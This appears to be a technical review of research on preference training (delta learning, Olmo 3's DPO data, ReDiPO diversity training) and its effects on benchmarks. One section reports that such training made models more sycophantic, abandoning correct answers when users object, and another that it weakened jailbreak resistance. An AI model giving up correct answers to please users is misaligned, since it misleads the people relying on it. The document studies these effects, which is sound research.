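In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of contrasting two answers from the effect of imitating the chosen one. They hypothesized that, for some natural preference pairs, SFT on the chosen answers makes the model worse or at best doesn't help, while preference training on the same pairs makes the model's answers better than the chosen ones.

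The researchers first tested this on a feature that is easy to count, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally averaged 5.9 per answer. They trained it on answers with a fixed number of headings, then counted the headings in its answers to new prompts.

| Training | Headings in chosen answer | Headings in rejected answer | Average afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
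| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate answers with three headings lowered the number of headings it wrote. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings over two raised the number to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. The pairs favored more headings but set no limit. When both answers in a pair had the same number of headings, the model's count barely changed, so DPO doesn't add headings by itself.

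This result should apply to base-instruct pairs, because it doesn't depend on who wrote the answers. If an instruct model uses more headings than its base model, preferring the instruct model's answers teaches the trained model to use more headings than it already does. The effect would be in the same direction but weaker than in this experiment, where the answers differed mainly in their number of headings.

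Another of their experiments has the same structure as training an instruct model to prefer instruct-model answers to base-model answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct each answered 50,000 prompts, always taking the most probable next token. The researchers then trained the 8B model to prefer its own answers to the 3B model's, so the chosen answers were no better than what it could already write.

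| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Average over 8 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
| SFT on its own answers | 62.7 |
| DPO, own answers over the 3B model's | 64.3 |
| DPO, the 3B model's answers over its own | 63.2 |

The results are in the order the hypothesis predicts, and the reversed labels show that the direction of the preference matters. But the gain is only 0.4 points. Half of it comes from IFEval, where the score rose from 78.2 to 80.0. The score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, fell by 1.3. Differences this small may not recur in a second training run.

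Replacing the 3B model with the base version of Llama-3.1-8B would make this an instruct-over-base experiment. The quality gap would probably be larger, but less of it would come from a difference in ability. A 3B model knows less than an 8B model, but a base model has had the same pretraining as its instruct version and mostly lacks the habit of answering as an assistant. The instruct model being trained already has that habit.

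A larger gain came from weak answers by a mixture of older models. Geng and colleagues took UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset labeled by an AI judge, and removed every answer from models roughly as good as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or better. SFT on the remaining chosen answers cut that model's average score from 57.8 to 54.0, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 59.0. For the 8B model, SFT cut the average from 63.9 to 56.1, and DPO raised it to 64.5. DPO's gains were much smaller than SFT's losses, but training on weak pairs was at least much safer than imitating weak answers.

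### Weak pairs in full-scale post-training

Geng and colleagues then tried the idea on the complete post-training recipe for Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1. Tülu 3's developers had collected answers to about 271,000 prompts from a pool of strong models, including some with 70 billion parameters or more. GPT-4o scored the answers, at a cost of about $10,000, and the best answer to each prompt became the chosen one. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but took every chosen answer from one small instruct model and every rejected answer from the next smaller model in the same family, without using a judge to score them.

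| Training of Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Chosen source's own average | Average over 11 benchmarks | AlpacaEval 2 | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 | 12.2 | 31.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 15.8 | 39.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 24.9 | 40.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 36.1 | 42.6 |
| Tülu 3's own pairs | – | 63.0 | 32.8 | 42.6 |

The best source-labeled dataset matched the original one, even though GPT-4o rated the source-labeled dataset's chosen answers lower on average (3.98 out of 5, against 4.44). The recipe also worked on OLMo-2-7B-SFT, which scored 55.0 with the Qwen pairs and 54.8 with its developers' own preference data.

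The weak sources are weaker than Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the model they helped train, on average but not on every benchmark. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 on MATH, twice Tülu's score, so imitation may account for some of the improvement there. Imitation is a less likely explanation on GSM8K, where Llama 3.2 3B scored 75.7 and Tülu 76.0, yet training on the Llama pairs raised Tülu's score to 81.5.

The experiment also compared the source labels with GPT-4o's judgments of the Qwen 3B and 1.5B answers, and the two agreed on 80.5% of pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels instead didn't improve the average score, which was 62.9, against 63.4 with source labels. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels did better on TruthfulQA (62.4 against 57.7) but worse on AlpacaEval 2, probably because GPT-4o preferred longer answers and the benchmark penalizes length. So source labels can still be useful when about 20% of them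 are wrong. For base-instruct pairs, the error rate depends on the prompts. Karouzos and colleagues found a far higher rate on general instructions than on story prompts.

The small models that supplied the rejected answers also wrote longer answers than their larger counterparts. Llama 3.2 1B averaged 1,041 tokens per answer, against 779 for the 3B model, and Qwen 2.5 0.5B averaged 1,318, against 776 for the 1.5B model. Geng and colleagues suspect that the smaller models sometimes repeated themselves until they hit the length limit, a common fault in base models. Both datasets still improved the trained model, so some rejected answers with this fault are tolerable.

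### What did Olmo 3 train on?

Olmo 3 is the largest documented use of delta learning. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report, states that Qwen 3 32B generated every chosen answer for the Think model and Qwen 3 0.6B generated every rejected one. Both ran in thinking mode, which is added in post-training, so neither side came from a base model.

The Instruct model's dataset is more mixed. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that 125,000 pairs came from the same two Qwen models. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 chose the winning and losing answers from a pool of 23 open models, and another 10,000 were multi-turn conversations. The RLHF Book's slides *from research to practice* describe how the developers deliberately put weak models into the judged pool and used the worst answer as the rejected one.

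The developers used DPO on the Think model because they had run out of answers worth imitating, as this comparison on a development version of the 7B model shows.

| | Average over 10 benchmarks | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B (chosen source) | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B (rejected source) | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 62.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
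| More SFT on the chosen answers | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

Qwen 3 32B beat the Olmo model on all ten benchmarks, but training Olmo to imitate its answers lowered every score. The developers conjecture that these answers were weaker than the DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B answers Olmo had already learned from. Using the same Qwen answers as the preferred side of DPO pairs, with much worse answers as the rejected side, raised the average by 2.6 points, with the largest gains in competition mathematics (AIME) and programming (LiveCodeBench).

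The gains persisted through reinforcement learning. In a single run of each version, the model scored 74.1 when reinforcement learning followed DPO and 71.9 when it followed SFT directly. On AIME, the DPO model also solved more problems than the SFT model at least once in up to 32 tries. So DPO had done more than make the model repeat its best existing solution, even though its output was less varied.

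DPO on instruct-over-base pairs lowered the Olmo model's IFEval score by 4.5 points, even though the chosen source scored 25 points higher than the rejected source on this test of instruction following. A gap in some skill between two sources doesn't guarantee that the pairs will teach that skill. The prompts have to elicit answers that show the gap, and the model also learns from every other difference between the answers. Much of the text in these pairs was mathematical reasoning and code, where the sources differed even more.

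### Why can the gap between two weak sources help a stronger model?

Geng and colleagues prove that delta learning works in a simple setting, logistic regression. The task is to sort points in d dimensions into two classes, and the true boundary is a plane at right angles to a direction θ*. Every model is also a direction, and its accuracy depends only on its angle to θ*:

accuracy = 1 − angle/π

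A model pointing along θ* is always right, and one at a right angle to it is right half the time.

Two teachers label random points. The student trains to make the stronger teacher's label more probable and the weaker teacher's label less probable. Where the teachers agree, the two pushes cancel, so the student learns only from their disagreements. On average it moves along

v = θ_c − θ_r

where θ_c and θ_r are the directions of the chosen and rejected teachers, each scaled to length 1. Both teachers may point far from θ*, but the stronger one points less far from it, so their difference has a component in the right direction.

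That isn't quite enough, because v also contains the teachers' errors. Write α_c, α_r and α₀ for the cosines of the angles between θ* and the chosen teacher, the rejected teacher and the student. Let e₀ and e_v be the parts of the student's direction and of v that are perpendicular to θ*, which is where the errors lie. Training helps if

κ = (α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) − α₀ · (e₀ · e_v) > 0

The first term is the useful signal, which grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student approaches perfection. The second term, after the minus sign, is harmful when moving along v would amplify mistakes the student already makes.

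The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the student's cosine similarity with θ* rises by order κ² if κ is positive, d is large enough, the batch size grows in proportion to d, the learning rate is small, and the number of steps is limited. A student that trains too long will learn the teachers' errors as well as the useful difference between them.

Suppose the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. Their cosines are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31 respectively, and the useful signal is about 0.096. If the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's, the two sets of errors are nearly perpendicular in 2,000 dimensions, and the harmful term is typically only about 0.013. The proof shows that at least 90% of teacher pairs with these accuracies will improve the student.

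This statement about "most teacher pairs" doesn't cover instruct-over-base training from the instruct model, because there the chosen teacher is the student itself. Setting θ_c equal to the student's direction changes the condition to

κ = α₀ · (e₀ · e_r) − α_r(1 − α₀²) > 0

where e_r is the rejected teacher's error. If the two models' errors are unrelated, the term with e_r is close to zero and κ is negative for any rejected teacher that does better than chance. Training would then make the student worse, because moving away from a teacher that is right 60% of the time also means moving away from the truth. Training helps only if the rejected teacher makes enough of the student's own mistakes, in a more extreme form. For an 80% student and a 60% rejected teacher, the turning point comes when they agree on about 62.5% of points. With unrelated errors, they would agree on 58%.

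A base model and its instruct version probably meet that requirement easily, since the instruct version was trained from the base. The calculation also suggests a reason to take rejected answers from the model's own base version, or from a small model in the same family, rather than from an unrelated weak model. But the analogy is limited because the theorem uses a simpler loss than DPO, which has no reference model and does not reduce the weight of pairs that the student already separates. The theorem also considers only one kind of quality, whereas most of the difference between a base and an instruct answer may have nothing to do with correctness.

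### How good should the chosen answers be?

Geng and colleagues built 21 more datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen 2.5 instruct models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, to test what makes preference pairs useful. They always used the larger model's answers as the preferred ones and trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on each dataset.

Chosen answers had to be roughly as good as the starting model's own. Those from the 1.5B model, which averaged 11 points below the starting model, brought smaller gains than the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers would suggest. Once chosen answers reached the starting model's level, making them better added little. DPO with chosen answers from the 3B model even beat SFT on answers from the 72B model, but the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, had already been trained with SFT on strong data and may have had little to gain from more.

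This seems to conflict with *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, which used the same starting model and found that chosen answers matter far more than rejected ones. Part of the conflict comes from the benchmark, because that study's main results are AlpacaEval 2 scores. Geng and colleagues' three small-model datasets also produce very different AlpacaEval 2 scores, from 15.8 to 36.1, but their averages over 11 benchmarks range only from 59.3 to 63.4. Improving the chosen answers evidently raises a model's ratings from a judge of conversation much more than it changes the model's knowledge and reasoning.

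Instruct-over-base pairs meet the threshold exactly when the instruct model both writes the chosen answers and is the starting model, so this result is one of the easier ones to apply to these pairs. If training starts from a different, stronger instruct model, the chosen answers may fall below the threshold.

### How large should the contrast be?

GPT-4o rated 10,000 answers from each Qwen model from 1 to 5. Across the 21 datasets, the trained model improved as the gap between the two sources' average ratings widened to about 0.55 points, then leveled off. Tülu 3's own dataset fell on the same curve. Raw base answers would probably trail instruct answers by more than 0.55 points, so a base model should provide enough contrast as the rejected source, but an even worse source wouldn't improve the trained model further.

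Two of the datasets made the model worse. One preferred the 72B model's answers to the 32B model's, and the other preferred them to the 14B model's, so both had small gaps between the sources. The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers both fell during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that this likelihood displacement is especially harmful when both answers are much better than anything the starting model writes, because training then makes good behavior less likely. Base answers would at least avoid this problem, since few of them are that good.

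In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) at the bank Capital One recommend making the capability gap between sources as large as possible. They studied Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model from Nvidia, using pairs of solutions to 16,500 mathematics problems. The rejected solutions always came from s1-3B, the smallest model in a family tuned for reasoning, and the chosen ones came from six models ranging from s1-7B to Nemotron-49B.

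Scores on mathematics hardly depended on which model wrote the chosen solutions. Scores on science questions and programming, which weren't in the training data, rose as the chosen source got stronger. A judge model rated how well each step of a solution followed from the last, on a scale of 1 to 5. The average gap between chosen and rejected solutions on this measure grew from 0.96 with s1-7B to 2.08 with Nemotron-49B. Because the rejected source never changed, the gap widened only when the chosen solutions improved, so the experiment can't show whether the wider gap or the quality of the chosen solutions raised the scores.

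Lee and colleagues also looked at gaps within single pairs. They had Nemotron-4B write both solutions and tried all four combinations of correct and incorrect answers on the same 3,500 problems. The starting model averaged about 71.1% on mathematics, and every combination raised this to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even preferring an incorrect solution to a correct one. They conclude that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer.

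Alternatively, the labels may have mattered little, and some of the improvement may have come from training on any such pairs. In Geng and colleagues' test, by contrast, reversing the labels removed the gain. Lee and colleagues found small differences, and they kept the best-performing checkpoint from each run, which tends to inflate small gains.

Their result on selection is more useful for base-instruct pairs. From the 16,500 pairs of s1-32B and s1-3B answers, they kept the 5,000 that a judge rated furthest apart on one aspect of reasoning. Whichever aspect they used, training on these pairs scored within 0.65 points of training on the full set, which reached 60% on hard mathematics. Selecting by the coherence of the steps was the most reliable choice overall. A developer with many base-instruct pairs could use a judge to keep those that differ most in a quality worth teaching and discard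 those that differ mainly in style.

Two other studies support using smaller contrasts. One is *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which analyzed how to annotate answers, select prompts and pair answers for preference training. It recommends pairs with a moderate score margin and high absolute scores on both sides. Raw base-model answers score too low for this, and the margin between them and instruct-model answers is probably too large.

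*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents CLAIR, a method in which a strong model revises the starting model's answer with as few changes as it can. The revision becomes the chosen answer and the original the rejected one. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GPT-4-turbo's revisions and, for comparison, on several other datasets. In one of them, GPT-4-turbo's independently written answers were always chosen over Llama's, so the label depended only on which model wrote the answer. Training on the revisions gave the best results.

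These recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because "contrast" has several meanings. Geng and colleagues measured the gap in average quality between two sources. The moderate margins in *AIR* are score gaps between the two answers in a pair. CLAIR limits how much text differs between the answers, but a revision that changes one line of a calculation can still be much better than the original. Huang and Goyal's metric, which divides the useful difference in a pair by the total difference, would rate such a revision highly.

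A model can still learn from pairs whose answers are worded very differently. In Geng and colleagues' successful datasets, the average embedding similarity between the two answers was only about 0.12, where 1 means the same content, and it was no higher in Tülu 3's data. The argument for small revisions is that the model learns more from each pair and picks up fewer unintended lessons.

On this view, base and instruct answers differ a lot, but too many of the differences are incidental. A developer could use CLAIR's approach to address this. The instruct model would correct each base answer with as few changes as possible, and the developer would mark the corrected version as preferred over the original. Training would still discourage the stray anecdote in the bakery example, but not the unusual name, which would appear in both answers.

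### What else does the model pick up?

Always choosing one source's answers also passes on traits the developer never meant to reward. Blank and colleagues measured one such trait in Olmo 3, sycophantic agreement, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects. They asked each model 1,000 factual questions it could answer correctly, then objected in 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?", and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer.

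The rate for Olmo 3 7B Instruct rose from 12.5% after SFT to 31.6% after DPO. To find the cause of the increase, the researchers retrained the SFT checkpoint on parts and variations of the DPO data.

| Training after SFT | Sycophantic agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| DPO, Qwen 3 32B over 0.6B | 38.1% |
| DPO, GPT-judged pairs only | 21.1% |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 21.3% |
| DPO, Qwen 3 0.6B over 32B | 0.6% |

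Qwen 3 32B itself gave way in 13.6% of cases and Qwen 3 0.6B in 0.6%. The trained model therefore became almost three times as sycophantic as the source of its chosen answers. The heading experiment showed the same kind of overshoot, but here the trait isn't visible in the pairs. Only 11 conversations in the DPO dataset involved a user correcting a fact, and the chosen answer didn't give way to a false claim in any of them.

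Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on different pairs of sources and found that the log of the ratio of the sources' sycophancy rates predicted the trained model's rate well (R² = 0.76, where 1 is a perfect fit). The optimal policy for source-labeled pairs also depends on a log-ratio between the two sources, so this result is some of the best evidence that the theory describes real training, at least for the direction of change.

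The two sources' relative rates of sycophancy matter more than their sizes, and the larger source isn't always more sycophantic. OLMo 2 32B was sycophantic less often than OLMo 2 7B, and preferring its answers left the trained model's rate of sycophancy almost unchanged at 11.9%.

Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 examples that seemed most responsible for the model's sycophancy, but this didn't reduce it. The signal is apparently spread thinly over most of the pairs. Judged pairs from many models transferred less of it, which is an argument against taking every chosen answer from a single source.

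Reversing the labels nearly eliminated sycophancy, but it also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 56.3% to 39.3%. Part of that drop came from wordiness that the retrained model had picked up from the small model. The test allowed only 16 tokens per answer, so a fifth of the retrained model's replies ended before it gave an answer. Among the replies that did give one, about 50% were right, compared with 57% for the SFT model. With the labels the right way round, MMLU accuracy rose by only 1.4 points.

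Safety can also get worse. On one test of resistance to jailbreak prompts, Qwen 2.5 3B scored 49.0%, while the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 77.7%. After Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT to prefer the 3B model's answers, its score fell from 87.7% to 62.3%. The gap between the sources can't be the only cause, because the Llama pairs also lowered the score, to 73.0%, even though the larger Llama model resisted better than the smaller one. Tülu 3's own data lowered it to 68.7%. Geng and colleagues suspect the prompts that all these datasets share.

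Instruct models refuse harmful requests more often than base models do, so preferring their answers over a base model's favors safer behavior on refusals. But instruct models are probably also more sycophantic, because earlier research, as Blank and colleagues summarize it, traces sycophancy to post-training. If so, training an instruct model on these pairs would make it more sycophantic, even if no single pair showed a model giving in to a user. A developer can check for this before training by measuring how often each source shows a trait. The larger the ratio between the two rates, the more the trained model is likely to change.

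## Can base-model answers on the preferred side restore lost diversity?

Base-model answers can help restore some of the variety that post-training removes. The most direct test so far is ReDiPO, by Samuel and colleagues, which raised the number of distinct answers that three instruct models give in ten tries, with little measured loss of quality. However, an instruct model rewrote the base answers first, and the labels didn't depend on which model an answer came from. Nobody seems to have published a test of the simpler approach of always preferring raw base answers to instruct answers. At the usual β, the optimal policy for such pairs overshoots the base model.

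### How ReDiPO builds its pairs

Samuel and colleagues used the base and instruct versions of Qwen3-4B, OLMo-3-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B. They took 5,535 prompts from Dolly-15k, a public instruction dataset, and kept to open questions, brainstorming and creative writing, since such prompts usually have many good answers. Their pipeline handles each prompt as follows:

1. The base model and the instruct model each write 16 answers.
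2. The instruct model rewrites every base answer in its own style. Its instructions are to keep the answer, stance, tone and facts, and to add nothing that isn't closely tied to the draft.
3. A judge model, GPT-5.4 nano, screens out unsafe answers.
4. A reward model scores how well each remaining answer follows the prompt. The pipeline drops any answer that scores below 85% of the instruct model's average for that prompt.
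5. If fewer than ten answers remain, or fewer than two from the base model, the pipeline discards the prompt.
6. Every remaining answer gets a marginal diversity score, which is high if no other candidate resembles it.
7. The pipeline considers only pairs of answers whose reward scores differ by at most 6 points. In each pair, the answer with the higher diversity score becomes the chosen one.
8. The instruct model trains with DPO on the 25% of pairs that have the widest diversity gaps. No answer may appear in more than 16 pairs.

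Rewriting is meant to keep a base answer's idea and remove its rough form, which works only if the answer has an idea worth keeping. A human evaluator checked 30 rewrites for each model and found that 24 of LLaMA's, 21 of OLMo's and 15 of Qwen's fully kept the topic, while 4, 2 and 9, respectively, lost it entirely. Most of Qwen's losses came from empty or incoherent base outputs. In those cases, the instruct model presumably made up its own answer, which would then have counted as a base answer.

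| | LLaMA-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers sampled | 175,648 | 176,352 | 176,376 |
| Dropped as unsafe | 2,114 | 3,586 | 1,834 |
| Dropped for low quality | 102,331 | 95,749 | 84,111 |
| Prompts in the final dataset | 1,925 | 3,095 | 3,452 |
| Preference pairs | 15,957 | 25,577 | 31,185 |

The quality filter removed about half of all answers, including some from the instruct model. For LLaMA, the instruct model wrote about 87,800 answers, and 71,203 answers from both models passed both filters. Even if all of those came from the instruct model, the filters dropped about 16,600 of its answers, or 19%.

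The 85% rule may be part of the reason. The reward model's scores have no fixed range, so the rule allows a drop of 3 points when the instruct average is 20, but only 0.3 when it is 2. If the average is negative, the cutoff lies above it, and a typical instruct answer fails. Most prompts on which the base model did badly also dropped out, so the training data favors tasks that a base model can handle. For LLaMA, only 35% of the original prompts contributed pairs.

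The README of the public code, vsamuel2003's *ReDiPO*, describes the pipeline slightly differently. It lists no rewriting step, but it includes a filter that drops base outputs when the instruct model's answer is clearly better. The two descriptions may refer to the same script, but anyone repeating the experiment should check, because this filter would reduce the base model's contribution.

### What the labels reward

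An answer's marginal diversity, D, is 1 minus its similarity to the closest other candidate. The similarity is the cosine between the two texts' embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. These invented scores for the bakery prompt show how the labels come out:

| Candidate | Written by | Reward | Similarity to closest other | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea Breeze Bakery | Instruct | 21 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
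| The Sea Breeze Bakehouse | Instruct | 20 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Ocean Breeze Bakery | Base, rewritten | 20 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Tidal Crumb | Instruct | 19 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Gull & Grain | Base, rewritten | 18 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

All the rewards are within 6 points of one another, so every pair qualifies. A base-model answer wins only if it is unlike the others. "Gull & Grain", from the base model, beats both of the instruct model's Sea Breeze names by the widest margin, but "Ocean Breeze Bakery", also from the base model, loses to the instruct model's "Tidal Crumb".

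Samuel and colleagues don't report how often the chosen answer came from the base model. It probably did more than half the time, since base models give more varied answers. But the pipeline guarantees only two base-derived candidates per prompt, so the share could be much lower on some prompts.

Marginal diversity is in effect a test of rarity. Suppose that a prompt has 20 candidates, and that one kind of answer makes up a share q of everything the two models write. For any candidate of that kind, the chance that at least one of the other 19 matches it is

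1 − (1 − q)¹⁹

This is 99.9% if q is 30%, 62% if q is 5%, and 17% if q is 1%. A common answer nearly always has a near-duplicate and loses, while a rare one usually has none and wins.

The rejected answers are therefore mostly ones the instruct model already gives often. This should limit the squeezing effect, which is worst when the rejected text is already unlikely. Rewriting should also help, because it puts the base model's ideas into wording the instruct model would plausibly use.

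The loss also has a feature that limits how far training can go. Samuel and colleagues used label smoothing, which treats each label as having a 5% chance of being wrong:

loss = −0.95 · log σ(m) − 0.05 · log σ(−m)

Ordinary DPO loss keeps falling as the margin m grows, but this loss is lowest at m = log(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 2.9. To reach that margin, the log-ratios of the two answers would have to differ by 29 with β = 0.10, as for LLaMA, and by 98 with β = 0.03, as for the other two models. Training probably stopped well short of this, since it made one pass through the data and changed only low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of added weights.

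### What happened to diversity

The main test was NoveltyBench, a set of 100 prompts that allow many different answers, such as requests for a random choice, a story or an opinion. The model answers each prompt ten times, and a trained classifier groups answers that are functionally equivalent. The score is the average number of groups per prompt, which ranges from 1, when all ten answers to every prompt are equivalent, to 10, when no two are.

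The other four benchmarks, including IFEval, measure quality and safety. In MTBench, a judge model scores answers to 80 multi-turn questions on a scale of 1 to 10. The HarmBench figure is the share of direct harmful requests that the model fulfills, so lower is better. Arena-Hard compares the model's answers to 500 difficult prompts with GPT-4o's answers.

| Model | Version | Distinct answers in 10 | MTBench | IFEval | HarmBench | Arena-Hard |
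|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Base | 8.78 | 5.48 | 34.9% | 41.3% | 19.5% |
| | Instruct | 2.56 | 7.45 | 81.7% | 4.2% | 28.8% |
| | ReDiPO | 6.00 | 7.04 | 81.2% | 2.9% | 28.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | Base | 8.17 | 5.01 | 22.9% | 55.4% | 14.6% |
| | Instruct | 5.57 | 6.92 | 82.3% | 10.4% | 14.0% |
| | ReDiPO | 7.43 | 6.96 | 84.3% | 8.3% | 14.0% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Base | 8.79 | 4.38 | 8.9% | 52.5% | 13.4% |
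| | Instruct | 5.16 | 6.48 | 74.3% | 22.5% | 19.3% |
| | ReDiPO | 7.42 | 6.59 | 68.4% | 19.2% | 18.6% |

ReDiPO closed about 55% of the gap between the instruct and base models' diversity for Qwen, 72% for OLMo and 62% for LLaMA. These gains are well outside the confidence intervals. A system prompt requesting unusual or original answers had much less effect, with the instruct models scoring 3.75, 6.34 and 5.21 when averaged over three wordings. Longer answers don't explain ReDiPO's gains, because LLaMA's answers hardly changed in length, and ordinary DPO made OLMo's answers longer than ReDiPO did without increasing diversity.

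The base model's score is an imperfect target, however, because NoveltyBench counts distinct answers whether or not they are good. When asked to name one style of combat sport, the LLaMA base model answered "martial arts" twice and gave a list three times. The instruct model named one sport each time, but eight of its ten answers were boxing. After ReDiPO, the model answered boxing four times, wrestling and karate twice each, and judo and Brazilian jiu-jitsu once each. It was more useful on that prompt than either original model, even though the base model has a higher average score.

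The results are less impressive on the monster prompt, where much of the new variety consists of variations on the instruct model's most common theme. Samuel and colleagues count ten distinct monsters in ten answers from the ReDiPO version of Qwen, up from six. But seven of the names still contain "Glimmer" or "Gloom", and three of the backstories are about a child called Elara. The base model's ten answers include a serpent, a lich and a malfunction of ancient technology.

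A single measure can miss that kind of sameness. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that in creative writing, models still converged on a few emotional arcs and a few types of opening after training with methods meant to preserve diversity. Metrics based on wording or embeddings had missed this. NoveltyBench uses a classifier rather than embeddings, but ReDiPO's labels depend on embeddings. Its training may therefore reward differences in subject matter and leave the structure of a story unchanged.

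### What happened to quality and safety

The clearest loss is LLaMA's drop on IFEval from 74.3% to 68.4%. The confidence intervals overlap slightly, but a drop of almost 6 points is too large to ignore. The diversity labels may not have caused the drop, since two comparison methods trained for the same number of steps lowered the score further. Ordinary DPO, with higher-reward answers on the preferred side, lowered it to 64.5%, and DivPO, another diversity method, lowered it to 60.4%. Qwen's MTBench score also fell by 0.41 points, again with overlapping intervals.

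Arena-Hard scores changed by less than a point for every model, but for OLMo this is weak evidence that the benefit of post-training was preserved. The OLMo base model scored 14.6% and the instruct model 14.0%, so the test as run showed no benefit from post-training and was unlikely to detect a partial loss of it.

HarmBench scores improved for all three models, but the confidence intervals overlap in every case. Comparing individual answers is more sensitive, because each model faced the same requests before and after training. Across the three models, 28 unsafe answers became safe and 12 safe answers became unsafe. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, a split this uneven would happen less than 2% of the time. This calculation assumes the changes are more independent than they are, since the three models shared the same requests, but ReDiPO probably didn't make the models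 less safe on direct requests. Samuel and colleagues didn't test requests disguised to get around a model's safeguards.

A larger problem is that these benchmarks scored different answers from the ones NoveltyBench counts. IFEval, HarmBench and Arena-Hard used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most probable next token. MTBench used temperatures from 0 to 0.7, and NoveltyBench used 1. The results suggest that each model's most probable answer stayed about as good as before, but they provide little evidence about the quality or safety of the rarer answers that account for the gain in diversity.

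Samuel and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the most varied answers to 100 validation prompts, subject to loose limits on lost reward and safety. The average reward could fall by no more than 6 points, and the share of safe answers by no more than 15 percentage points. Finding out whether the rarer answers are good would require scoring all ten NoveltyBench answers and counting only those that are both distinct and acceptable.

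### How much did the base answers contribute?

ReDiPO takes material from the base model and also labels pairs by diversity. To find out which parts of the method matter, Samuel and colleagues removed them one at a time for OLMo-3-7B:

| Version | Distinct answers in 10 | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct model | 5.57 | – |
| Random pairs | 5.76 | 10% |
| No rewriting | 6.64 | 58% |
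| No limit on reward differences | 7.18 | 87% |
| No quality filter | 7.21 | 88% |
| Full method | 7.43 | 100% |

With random pairs, the data still included the base-derived answers, but the labels no longer favored the less common answer, and almost all of the gain disappeared. Including base-derived answers in DPO therefore does little without the diversity labels.

The experiment doesn't show whether the base-model answers are also essential. Testing that would require a run with the same labels but only instruct answers as candidates, and Samuel and colleagues report none. They do compare their method with ordinary DPO and DivPO, but they don't say whether those methods used only instruct answers or the full pool, so the comparisons can't replace the missing run.

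Either result is plausible. The Qwen instruct model gives only 2.56 distinct answers in ten, so a pool of 16 would offer few alternatives to prefer. Qwen also gained the most from ReDiPO, which fits the idea that base answers supply what the instruct model no longer produces. But the OLMo and LLaMA instruct models give more than five distinct answers in ten, which should be enough to build many useful pairs, so base answers may have added much less for those models.

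The run without rewriting comes closest to testing raw base answers on the chosen side. It kept more than half of the gain, and the model scored close to the instruct model on MTBench (6.81 against 6.92), IFEval (82.6% against 82.3%) and HarmBench (10.0% against 10.4%). Raw base answers therefore don't necessarily ruin a model. However, these answers had passed the quality filter and were paired only with answers of similar reward, which removed most of the runaway endings and incoherent replies. The choice of preferred answer also still depended on diversity, and a raw base answer could be on either side.

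Two things could explain the smaller gain without rewriting. Fewer base answers may have passed the filter when the instruct model hadn't rewritten them, leaving less variety to learn from. Or their rough style may have increased the difference measured by the embedding model, so that some pairs rewarded style where rewritten pairs would have rewarded a new idea. Counting the base answers that passed the filter in this run would help decide between these explanations.

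The remaining parts of the method matter less for diversity, and the evidence that they protect quality is weak. Samuel and colleagues cite lower MTBench scores without the quality filter (6.71) and without the reward limit (6.89). The full method scores 7.05 in their ablation results, but the same model scores 6.96 in their main results. If 6.96 is right, removing the reward limit lowered the score by only 0.07.

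Nine further runs varied the reward limit and the share of pairs kept. With the tightest limit, 1 point instead of 6, the model still gave between 6.30 and 7.17 distinct answers, so most of the gain doesn't depend on choosing answers with clearly lower rewards. The range at that limit comes entirely from varying the share of pairs kept, and keeping 50% gave the most variety at two of the three limits. These results contradict the paper's claims that the share hardly matters and that 25% is consistently the best choice.

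Each result comes from a single training run, so the confidence intervals don't include variation between runs. A difference as small as that between 7.21 and 7.43 could easily be due to chance, but the gap between 5.76 and 7.43 is much less likely to be. Samuel and colleagues also caution that they tested only models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and trained only LoRA adapters. The code repository lists the paper as under review, and nobody seems to have published an independent replication.

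### Finding variety without a base model

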